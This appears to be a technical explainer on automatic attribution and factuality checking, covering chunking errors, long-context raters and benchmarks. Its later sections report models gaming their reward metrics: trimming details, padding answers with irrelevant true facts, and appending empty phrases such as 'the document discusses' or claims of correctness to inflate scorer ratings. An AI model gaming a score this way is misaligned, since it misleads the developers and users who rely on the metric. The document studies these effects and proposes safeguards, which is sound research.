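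Dispersion is the share of the non-evidence text that lies between pieces of evidence. Suppose a text of 100,000 tokens contains two relevant passages of 500 tokens each. If the stretch from the start of the first passage to the end of the second is 50,000 tokens, the dispersion is 49,000/99,000, or 0.49. If that stretch is only 2,000 tokens, the dispersion is 0.01.

Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models, and fitted a statistical model to the scores. They compared texts at the 25th and 75th percentiles of length for each task. The longer text lowered the predicted score by 1.1 percentage points when the evidence was close together and by 2.0 points when it was widely spread. It lowered the predicted score by 0.8 points when the evidence was a small share of the text and by 1.6 points when it was a larger share.

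These small effects are encouraging for recent models. But the study tested answering questions, not checking answers, and it compared different questions instead of moving the evidence within one text. The selection of questions may also hide some of the difficulty, because when a dataset did not mark the evidence, Qin and colleagues kept a question only if a model could answer it in all three attempts from the passages they had found.

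Only 11 per cent of the questions had all their evidence in one continuous block, which is a problem for the most common way of handling long sources.

### Chunking and its two errors

Chunking means cutting the source into pieces that fit the classifier and checking the claim against each one. The claim passes if any piece supports it. If *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the *K* chunks of document *d*, *c* is the claim, and *A* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", Godbole and Jia write the rule as

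*A*(*d*, *c*) = maxₖ *A*(*d*ₖ, *c*)

RARR takes the same kind of maximum over its snippets, so chunking shares RARR's two weaknesses. But a search has already selected RARR's snippets, whereas chunking checks every part of the document, relevant or not.

The rule wrongly rejects claims whose evidence is split between two chunks. No single 500-token chunk of Perrin's novel shows that John was the father, so even a perfect classifier would reject that claim.

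How often chunking separates two facts depends on the distance between them. If they are *g* tokens apart and the boundaries between chunks of *C* tokens fall at random, the probability that a boundary separates them is *g*/*C*, reaching 1 when *g* equals *C*. Facts 200 tokens apart end up in different chunks 40 per cent of the time with 500-token chunks and 10 per cent with 2,000-token chunks. Overlapping the chunks also helps, because if each chunk repeats the last 250 tokens of the one before, any evidence that fits within 250 tokens will be complete in at least one chunk. Neither longer chunks nor overlap helps with facts several chapters apart.

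The opposite error is a false "yes", which becomes more likely with every extra chunk. Let *a* be the chance that the classifier wrongly accepts an unsupported claim on any one chunk. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "yes" in *K* chunks is

1 − (1 − *a*)ᴷ

With an error rate of 2 per cent and 20 chunks, the chance of at least one false "yes" is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent. With 100 chunks it is 87 per cent. *Les Misérables* would make more than 1,400 chunks of 500 tokens, so a false "yes" would be almost certain. To keep that chance at 5 per cent for the whole book, the classifier could make only about one error per 28,500 chunks.

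The two errors can cancel out. A claim that needs two chunks has the same 33 per cent chance of a "yes" from a chunk that doesn't support it. Because the claim is attributable, a test that only compares verdicts with human labels would count that "yes" as correct. A person would have to read the chunk that produced it to notice the mistake.

Independence is a doubtful assumption, though. Most chunks of a novel have nothing to do with a given claim and are easy to reject. The risky ones mention the same people and events as the claim, and a classifier that gets one of them wrong may well get the next wrong too. A single wrong "yes" is enough to mark the claim as supported, so further errors on it do no more harm. If each of 20 chunks has a 2 per cent error rate, the overall chance of a wrong "yes" could be anywhere from 2 per cent, if the errors always coincide, to 40 per cent, if they never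 do.

Unsupported claims also differ in how likely they are to get a false "yes" from the classifier. Suppose nine in ten never get one, and the tenth has a 20 per cent chance of getting one on each chunk. The average error rate per chunk is still 2 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of the claims would get a false "yes" on at least one of 20 chunks.

### An experiment with one classifier

Godbole and Jia measured the effect of chunking on Bespoke-7B, which doesn't need it for documents of this size. They ran the model on documents of more than 500 words from 12 datasets, once with full documents and once with a 500-token limit. The table shows the results for five of the datasets, in per cent.

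| Dataset | Attributable claims accepted: full | Chunked | Unattributable claims rejected: full | Chunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 92.3 | 83.0 | 24.4 | 37.8 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum (dialogue summaries) | 91.6 | 83.8 | 52.5 | 60.2 |
| WiCE (sentences from Wikipedia) | 84.4 | 63.3 | 86.5 | 90.6 |
| ExpertQA (answers to specialists) | 65.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| RAGTruth (answers to search questions) | 86.0 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 85.7 |

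The true positive rate fell on all 12 datasets, by an average of 7 points, as expected for claims that need more than one chunk. But the true negative rate rose on 11 datasets and stayed the same on the other, although more chances for a false "yes" should have lowered it.

There are two likely reasons. Many of the documents were probably only a few chunks long, so the classifier had few extra chances to go wrong. The experiment also compares chunking with reading the full document, where the classifier makes mistakes too. Suppose it wrongly accepts 40 per cent of unattributable claims when it reads the full document, but only 20 per cent on each of two chunks. If the errors are independent, the chunked version would wrongly accept 36 per cent. The classifier might make fewer mistakes on a single chunk because the chunk contains fewer of the claim's words, and these evaluators tend to accept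 claims that share wording with the source.

The rise in the true negative rate therefore shouldn't be expected to carry over to novels, which may have a thousand chunks. Even on these shorter documents, chunking lowered balanced accuracy on nine of the 12 datasets, most of all on WiCE, where it fell from 85.5 to 76.9 per cent.

Chunking can also distort the score of a whole system. Annotators found 9.6 per cent of the claims in Llama 2 13B's CNN/DailyMail summaries unattributable. Bespoke-7B flagged 15.7 per cent of the claims as unattributable when given full articles and 25.9 per cent when given chunks.

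### Finding the claims that chunking splits

To find the claims most at risk, Godbole and Jia compared the wording of each claim with the full document and with its chunks. Their measure, R2-diff, uses ROUGE-2 precision, the same measure of copied wording as in their test of bias:

R2-diff = ROUGE-2(*d*, *c*) − maxₖ ROUGE-2(*d*ₖ, *c*)

The claim "Harrison was born in 1943 and released Wonderwall Music in 1968", for example, has ten two-word sequences. If one chunk contains "Harrison was born in 1943" and another contains "released Wonderwall Music in 1968", the full document has eight of the ten sequences and each chunk has four. R2-diff is then 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.4. A value above zero means that no single chunk has all of the claim's two-word sequences that appear in the document.

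For claims with an R2-diff above zero, chunking changed the verdict from "yes" to "no" more than 10 per cent of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. The opposite change always occurred less than 5 per cent of the time. When R2-diff was zero, fewer than 10 per cent of verdicts changed on 9 of the 11 datasets, and Godbole and Jia attribute those changes to noise in the classifier. These results support the explanation that splitting the evidence causes many of the rejections. They don't show how many of the new rejections were wrong, because the verdicts were compared with each other and not with human labels.

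R2-diff is quick to compute and needs no labels, so it is useful for picking out claims for a person to check. But it can miss claims that require inference. Suppose one chunk contains "Born on 25 February 1943" and another contains "Wonderwall Music was released in November 1968". The claim "George Harrison was 25 when Wonderwall Music was released" needs both, but it shares no two-word sequence with the first chunk, so R2-diff is zero. It can also be above zero for trivial reasons, such as an "of the" in a different chunk.

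### A stress test on longer documents

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) examines whether six automatic scorers give stable results on longer sources. It uses human-written summaries of science fiction stories, European human rights judgments and sets of computer science papers. The sources average between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens, much longer than a typical news article but much shorter than a novel.

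GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways that were supposed to keep its meaning:

- paraphrasing it
- simplifying its sentences
- replacing words with synonyms
- using a smaller vocabulary
- rewriting statements as equivalent negations
- making it more concise
- adding an unrelated sentence from the source

A good scorer should give nearly the same score before and after an edit that keeps the meaning. The table shows average scores on the legal summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the edits. The MiniCheck model here is Bespoke-7B. AlignScore and UniEval are also trained models, and the two versions of SummaC combine entailment scores for pairs of sentences.

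| Scorer | Original | Paraphrased | More concise | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

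MiniCheck and UniEval were the most stable, except on the negated summaries. AlignScore, SummaC-Conv and BARTScore fell sharply on paraphrased legal text, which is a weakness in a check that should depend on meaning.

The drop in scores on negated summaries is much weaker evidence. When Mujahid and colleagues used an entailment model to check that the edits had kept the meaning, it found contradictions in 54 to 68 per cent of the negated sentences, compared with at most 5 per cent for any other edit. They argue that sentence-by-sentence checking can mistake a harmless negation for a contradiction. But in the example they print, the original says that certain neural networks "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" and the edited version says they do not, so a scorer would be right to give the edited version a lower score.

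The added sentence is not a fair test of stability either. It comes from the source, so the source supports it, and a supported sentence should raise an average over sentences.

The study had no human ratings of support, so it measures stability and not accuracy. A scorer that gave every summary 0.5 would look perfect. BARTScore seems stable on the science fiction summaries mainly because it gives nearly all of them a score close to zero.

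The amount of source text given to the scorer affects its ratings. For each summary sentence, the program retrieves the most similar source sentences, along with the sentences on either side of each one. The scorer rates the summary sentence against each of these snippets, and the program keeps the highest score. On the legal summaries, extending each snippet from one sentence to five raised AlignScore's average from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60.

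MiniCheck also read the full documents in the main test, where it averaged 0.84. On the science fiction stories, it averaged 0.19 with five-sentence snippets and 0.56 with the full story. Experts wrote these summaries, so most of their sentences are probably true to the source, and many of the low scores are probably mistakes caused by missing context. But more text might also raise the scores of unsupported sentences, and the study didn't include a set of unsupported sentences to test this.

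Mujahid and colleagues also looked for an effect of dispersed evidence. They had no labels for where the evidence was, so they measured each summary sentence's average similarity to all the sentences in the source. They took a high average to mean a broad claim that condenses many parts of the text. As this average rose, scores fell for the legal and science fiction summaries but often rose for the computer science ones. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that several papers may state the same fact, which makes a claim similar to more sentences and easier to confirm. The measure doesn't show whether a claim needs evidence from many passages or is repeated in many passages.

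### Smaller pieces or larger ones

SummaC divides the source most finely. It compares single sentences, so each premise is about as short as those the model was trained on. The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest score for each sentence being checked and averages these scores, as RARR does. SummaC-Conv replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores, so one stray high score has less influence.

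Neither version processes two source sentences together, so SummaC can't combine Harrison's birth date with the album's release date if they are in separate sentences, or resolve "he" when the name is in another sentence. It also needs many runs. A science fiction story in the stress test has about 457 sentences and its summary about 12, which makes more than 5,000 pairs. Extra context helped SummaC-ZS only a little on the legal judgments, where using five-sentence snippets instead of single sentences raised its average from 0.36 to 0.39.

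SCALE, a method from 2023, takes the opposite approach. It compares each sentence of an answer with large chunks of the source and keeps the highest score. Larger chunks separate fewer facts, keep more pronouns near the names they refer to, and leave fewer comparisons that could produce a false "yes". But the model has to find the relevant sentences in a longer premise, so it may be more likely to misjudge any given chunk. The best chunk size therefore depends on the model, and no size short of the whole document will keep the 1966 chapters of Perrin's novel together with John's confession.

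### Retrieving passages first

A search can bring distant passages together, which chunking can't do, but it may miss one of them. Karpinska and colleagues tested this in 2024 with BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. For each claim, they gave GPT-4o the highest-ranked excerpts, which averaged 285 words each.

| Text given to GPT-4o | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
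|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 33.7% | 90.0% |
| 25 excerpts | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| 50 excerpts | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Whole book | 77.5% | 75.9% |

(The last row covers only the books that fitted into GPT-4o's input, so the comparison with it is rough.)

With five excerpts, the model rejected most claims, both true and false. Its true negative rate of 90 per cent is misleading on its own, because a model that hasn't been given the evidence will usually answer "no". With more excerpts, the model accepted more true claims but also more false ones.

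Adding excerpts helped more with some kinds of claim than others. With 50 excerpts, about 17 per cent of a book on average, GPT-4o judged both claims correctly in 73 per cent of the pairs that needed only a sentence or two, 46 per cent of those that needed a longer passage and 41 per cent of those that needed the whole book. BM25 also ordered the excerpts by relevance rather than by their place in the story, which makes it harder to follow how events lead to one another.

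Newer systems are designed to fix these problems. In Zhu and colleagues' ClueWeaver, one model reads the book in segments and selects passages that may contain clues. A second model receives those passages in story order, with paragraph numbers, and gives an answer. Training penalises the first model more for missing a useful passage than for keeping a useless one, because the second model can't recover evidence it never receives. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) organises each novel as a graph and retrieves evidence by following its links.

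The gain from the graph is modest so far. A 9-billion-parameter model correctly answered 46.2 per cent of questions about thirty novels when given only the most recent stretch of text, 51.7 per cent with ordinary retrieval by meaning, and 53.9 per cent with the best graph method. These percentages are consistent with a test of 234 questions, which would make the graph's lead over ordinary retrieval five questions.

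A system can also check chunks first and then read the full text. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes one that labels each claim against single chunks, then has a model judge every claim again with the whole context. The second prompt depends on the first label. If no chunk supported a claim, the prompt includes a warning that the evidence may be split between chunks. The first check may suggest where to look, but the model must extract its final evidence from the full text.

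Checking claims against the whole source can recover those that chunking wrongly rejects, and it can correct an apparent contradiction that a later passage resolves. But it requires a model that can read the whole source, so it can't help a system that uses chunks because of its input limit. It also brings back any errors the model makes on long inputs.

### Raters that read the whole book

Full-context raters receive the whole text, but the *Les Misérables* scores couldn't show whether they use it, because no one had labelled those answers by hand. NoCha is a better test, with 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024 so that models were unlikely to know the plots from training. Each pair has a true claim and a false one that differ in one respect.

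A model judges the two claims separately and gets credit only if it is right about both. Answering "true" every time would be right for half the claims but score zero on pairs, and random guessing would score 25 per cent. Scoring by pair also exposes lucky answers. One model correctly accepted that a narrator had hinted early on at how a victim dies, but denied that any such hints existed when it judged the other claim. New readers of six of the books checked 152 claims and agreed with the original labels on 148, or 97.4 per cent.

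NoCha's instructions are close to the AIS standard. The model should answer "true" only if the entire statement is true based on the book. But the false claims were written as opposites of true ones, so they conflict with the story. NoCha therefore doesn't show how well a rater rejects a plausible detail that the book never mentions, which is a common kind of unsupported claim.

*FABLES*, an earlier dataset from 2024, is closer to ordinary use because its claims come from book summaries written by language models. It reports that the model raters of the time could not reliably detect unfaithful claims, even when given the full book. Most of the unfaithful claims were about events or the state of a character or relationship, and checking them often meant reasoning over long stretches of the story.

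Models have improved greatly since then, but the results from 2026 are mixed. In August, Zhu and colleagues reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 64.9 per cent on NoCha claims and GPT-5 nano scored 60.4 per cent. These seem to be scores for single claims, where guessing gives 50 per cent and human readers score 97.4 per cent. ClueWeaver, built on a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 61.3 per cent, while its base model scored 49.5 per cent when given only the beginning of each book.

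These percentages correspond to 111 claims, so each has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the differences between the top three could easily be chance. Karpinska and colleagues released only the claims about four classic novels, to keep the rest out of training data. If Zhu and colleagues used those claims, the models may already have known the plots. Both commercial models are small and inexpensive, so their scores don't show what the largest models of 2026 can do.

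Claims about a whole work still look difficult to check. *Too Long, Didn’t Model* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models could report a novel's plot, the makeup of its fictional world and how much time passes in it. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of an average NoCha book. The paper appeared in March, and newer models may do better.

Single facts are much easier to check. *VELC-Bench* (Dilmegani, July 2026) tested claims about company results, such as Adobe's revenue for a quarter. The false claims changed the figure by 8 to 25 per cent. With a source of 850,000 tokens, Claude Fable 5 accepted 90 per cent of the true claims and rejected 94 per cent of the false ones.

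However, Claude Fable 5 received those 850,000 tokens as a file and used search tools to find the figure, so the result is evidence for retrieval, not for reading the full context at once. With 50 claims of each kind, the gap between 90 and 94 per cent is only two claims, which is too small to support Dilmegani's interpretation that confirming a figure is harder than rejecting one.

### Where the evidence is

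A full-context rater's accuracy may also depend on where the evidence is in the source. In *Lost in the Middle*, Nelson Liu and colleagues described the best-known pattern, in which models used information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle. But on novels, models of the same period did worse when the evidence came after the first 100,000 tokens, even when it was at the very end.

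Chunking largely avoids this problem because the classifier reads a chunk from the last chapter the same way as one from the first. Cutting off the end of a text makes the problem as bad as possible, since the classifier never sees any evidence after the cut. Retrieval can reduce or worsen the problem, depending on how the program orders the passages.

Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when the evidence is well placed. Karpinska and colleagues tested this with four collections of short stories, giving models the same claims with either the relevant story alone (about 21,000 tokens) or the whole collection (about 129,000). Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower with the whole collection, while the scores of the two Gemini 1.5 models changed little. Since the claims and the relevant story stayed the same, this is good evidence that extra text can cause errors. But adding the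 other stories also moved the relevant one, so the test doesn't separate the effect of extra text from the effect of position.

To measure the effect of position alone, an experimenter could keep the total length fixed and vary how much of the unrelated text comes before the story. Separate true positive and true negative rates for each position would show whether the rater misses evidence, accepts unsupported claims, or both. Dilmegani's test partly does this by placing its figures 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the way through the source. But Claude Fable 5's result can't show how position affects full-context raters, because a search tool can go straight to a figure wherever it is.

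## What happens when systems are tuned to the score

Most of the tests so far applied AutoAIS to answers that a system had already written. Developers can also use the score inside the system, to choose which passage it cites or to train the model that writes the answers. This often improves the answers, but the score tends to rise more than the answers improve, because selecting for high scores also favours answers that AutoAIS wrongly marks as supported.

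### Choosing the passage with the highest score

In this invented example, a search returns four passages for the same answer. The second column gives the share of human raters who would accept each passage as support.

| Passage | Share of raters accepting | Classifier's probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 |

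The classifier's errors average zero across the four passages. But a system that cites the passage with the highest probability will cite B, which the classifier overrates by 0.3. Citing B instead of a random passage raises the expected human acceptance from 0.5 to 0.6 and the expected score from 0.5 to 0.9. With more passages to choose from, the system is more likely to cite one that the classifier badly overrates.

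In 2022, Bohnet and colleagues had two question-answering systems each retrieve 50 passages and cite the one with the highest AutoAIS score. For the system that reads passages before answering, the share of answers that human raters found attributable rose from 65.5 to 71.4 per cent. For the system that answers from memory and then searches for support, it rose from 55.6 to 59.0 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the second gain could be chance.

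Human raters scored both systems lower than expected from their AutoAIS scores, based on the straight line that fit the other systems well. Bohnet and colleagues left both systems' AutoAIS scores out of the main results because both used AutoAIS as a component. They urged other researchers to distinguish between using an automatic score inside a system and using it for evaluation.

The first gain may not come only from better citations. The system's exact-match score also rose, from 41.1 to 53.3 per cent, so its answers must have changed. The systems that read all 50 passages before answering also scored 53.3 per cent. If the reranked system used the same answers as those systems, a fairer baseline is the 63.3 per cent that raters gave the better of them. AutoAIS selection would then have added about 8 points.

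### An editor that copies its source

A system that can rewrite the answer has an easier way to raise its score. Gao and colleagues point out that it could replace the answer with the text of any document it has retrieved. Every document supports itself, so the new answer would be 100 per cent attributable, even if it had nothing to do with the question.

For this reason, they also measured how much of the original text RARR preserves. Let *x* be the original text and *y* the revised one. Lev(*x*, *y*) is the number of characters that an editor would have to insert, delete or replace to turn *x* into *y*. The automatic part of the measure is

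Pres(*x*, *y*) = max(1 − Lev(*x*, *y*) / length(*x*), 0)

Human annotators also judge whether the revision completely keeps the original intent. If it doesn't, preservation is 0. The final score is the harmonic mean of attribution *A* and preservation *P*:

2*AP* / (*A* + *P*)

The copying editor has an attribution of 1 and a preservation of about 0, so its harmonic mean is also about 0. An ordinary average would give it 0.5.

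The table compares three editors on PaLM's answers to factual questions, using human ratings of attribution. EFEC is an earlier editor, and LaMDA is a Google dialogue model that looks up its own evidence.

| Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4 | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3 | 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
| RARR | 35.4 | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |

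EFEC has the highest attribution, partly because it often cuts a text down to one sentence. One text named the head of an Indian pay commission and said the commission was created in 2014 and submitted its report in 2016. RARR corrected the report year to 2015, while EFEC kept only the statement that the commission was created in 2014. Both revisions were fully attributable.

An editor that changes nothing can still get a fairly high harmonic mean. Leaving these answers unchanged would give an attribution of 35.4 and a preservation of 100, for a harmonic mean of 52.3, not far below RARR's 57.0. On dialogue answers RARR's lead is much larger, 41.5 against 23.3. The measure also penalises an editor for rewriting a text that was mostly wrong. It detects copying and cutting well, but readers also need the attribution scores before and after editing to see what the editing achieved.

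### Entailment as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment classifier from the TRUE project as the reward for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The reward for a summary is

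(1 − α) ln *P*(entailment) + α ln(*P*₀ / *P*₁)

Here *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the probabilities that the original model and the trained model give to the summary. The second term penalises the trained model for diverging from the original, which already wrote fluent summaries. A larger α strengthens the penalty.

The table compares this training with ordinary training and with a simpler method that removes training summaries the classifier rejects. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per model.

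| Training | Accepted by the classifier | Attributable, human ratings | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 21.7 |
| Filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 20.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 17.7 |

Human ratings of attribution doubled with the weaker penalty, and raters also found the summaries more concise and more often focused on the main points. But they still rejected over 40 per cent of the summaries, while the classifier's score alone would make the problem look almost solved.

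The classifier also became much worse at finding the errors that remained. Before the reward training, it rejected 36.1 per cent of summaries and the raters rejected 72.7 per cent, so it caught at most half of those that the raters rejected. Afterwards, it rejected 5.3 per cent and the raters rejected 43.4 per cent, so it caught at most an eighth. This comparison is rough because the classifier scored the whole test set. Most of the remaining errors were added names, numbers, places or job titles, and the classifier had accepted most of them.

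Some of the gain came from writing less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, nearly always from "no" to "yes", and found that 27 had lost a detail. One still mentioned that two people had been arrested, but no longer that it was on suspicion of manslaughter. By the end of training, the smallest model they trained, with 220 million parameters, wrote summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

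Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with rewards for citation recall and precision, as measured by ALCE, and for including facts from a reference answer. On ELI5, a set of mostly "how" and "why" questions, citation recall rose from 49.7 to 60.9 per cent and precision from 45.7 to 60.2, while the share of reference claims that the answers covered fell from 12.0 to 11.5 per cent. Without the reward for reference facts, the score for finding correct answers on a set of list questions fell from 17.5 to 12.6.

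These gains are harder to trust than those for summaries, because the TRUE classifier helped choose the training examples and also computed the final citation scores. Huang and colleagues inspected only 30 of the trained model's responses by hand, and did not compare them with responses from before training.

The shared classifier may also have affected the comparison of two training methods. In rejection sampling, a program generates several candidates, keeps those with the highest reward and trains the model on them. This raised citation recall on ELI5 to 58.8 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning used a smaller classifier to save time, so only rejection sampling rewarded the mistakes that the final evaluation would count as successes.

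### Correct but irrelevant

Later work has extended such rewards to reasoning and to answers without a fixed source. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds a reward for each reasoning step that a language model judges the evidence to entail. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on long answers, using an automatic checker that splits each answer into claims and compares them with web search results. If *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number supported, their full reward is

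*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*J*

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *J* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues tested several combinations. The last column shows how the trained model's answers compare with the original model's, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original's |
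|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail produced the most precise answers in the table, but they were also the least preferred. The trained model was adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. AIS, by design, does not measure relevance, so training on AutoAIS alone could have the same result.

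Chen and colleagues used different models in training and evaluation, both for checking claims and for comparing answers, so the 23-point rise in precision is unlikely to come only from the quirks of one model. But the training and evaluation checkers split answers into claims and search the web in the same way, so they could share mistakes. The study had no human ratings, which Chen and colleagues attribute to cost, citing an estimate of $4 per response.

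### Raising the score without changing the facts

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, raised scores without any training. They looked for two-word sequences that were unusually common in the summaries that automatic scorers rated highest. This search led them to the phrase "the document discusses", which they added to the end of other summaries. They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document.

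Neither addition contains any facts from the source, but they raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting real errors in a summary raised scores by a similar amount, and the difference in scores between large and small summarising models was often smaller than that. In one hand-picked example, AlignScore's rating of a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

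Appending a random sentence from the source also raised most scores, often by as much as correcting the errors did. If a score averages over sentences, a text with one supported sentence out of two scores 50 per cent. Adding three sentences copied from the source raises the score to 80 per cent without fixing the error.

The added phrases barely affected GPT-4o mini, which judged the summaries from written instructions. Ramprasad and Wallace found a different weakness using Wikipedia articles altered to contain false claims. With these articles, the model rated a true but unsupported summary above a false but supported one in 3.1 per cent of cases. With unaltered articles, it rated the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2 per cent of cases. A system trained to score well with such a rater could raise its score by writing what the rater already treats as true instead of what the source supports.

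Training can teach a model to use empty phrases that raise its score, even when nobody is looking for such phrases. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes training in which a language model graded responses against a list of criteria, and responses gained credit by claiming to be correct. The paper regraded the responses with a prompt that told the judge not to reward such claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. Scores fell, mostly because of the new prompt, and a program that checked the quotations lowered them only slightly further. The prompt changed two things at once, so it isn't clear how much requiring quotations helped.

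### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is a second automatic rater that isn't used in the tuning. Roit and colleagues used the question-based method Q². The Q² score rose from 41.1 to 54.8 with the weaker penalty, which supports the finding that the summaries improved. However, a second rater can't expose mistakes it shares with the first. It also stops being independent if developers keep checking its scores and release whichever version scores best.

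Human ratings of a sample are better evidence, but the sample has to come from the tuned system. Suppose that before tuning, an evaluator detected 80 per cent of unattributable claims and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of attributable ones. After tuning, a fifth of the system's claims are still unattributable, but the evaluator detects only 40 per cent of them. If its false alarm rate is unchanged, it flags 16 per cent of all claims. Correcting this figure with the old rates gives (16 − 10) / (80 − 10), or about 9 per cent, less than half the true error rate.

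The sample can be fairly small if the improvement is large. With 100 summaries per model, Roit and colleagues could easily detect a rise from 27 to 57 per cent, but not the rise from 27 to 31 per cent that came from filtering the training data.

Developers also need to measure completeness and usefulness separately, because neither a second support check nor human AIS ratings will show that answers have become shorter or less relevant. They may also need to measure how much of the evidence is useful. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) add such a measure in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, objecting that RARR's automatic score encourages systems to retrieve many irrelevant documents.

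Developers can include these measures in the reward, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does by combining factuality with general quality and a penalty for length. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added component gives the model something new to exploit. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a larger reward for detail lowered the preference rate back below 50 per cent, even though the reward still included a preference term. They could detect this because they used GPT-4o for the final comparisons and not in training.
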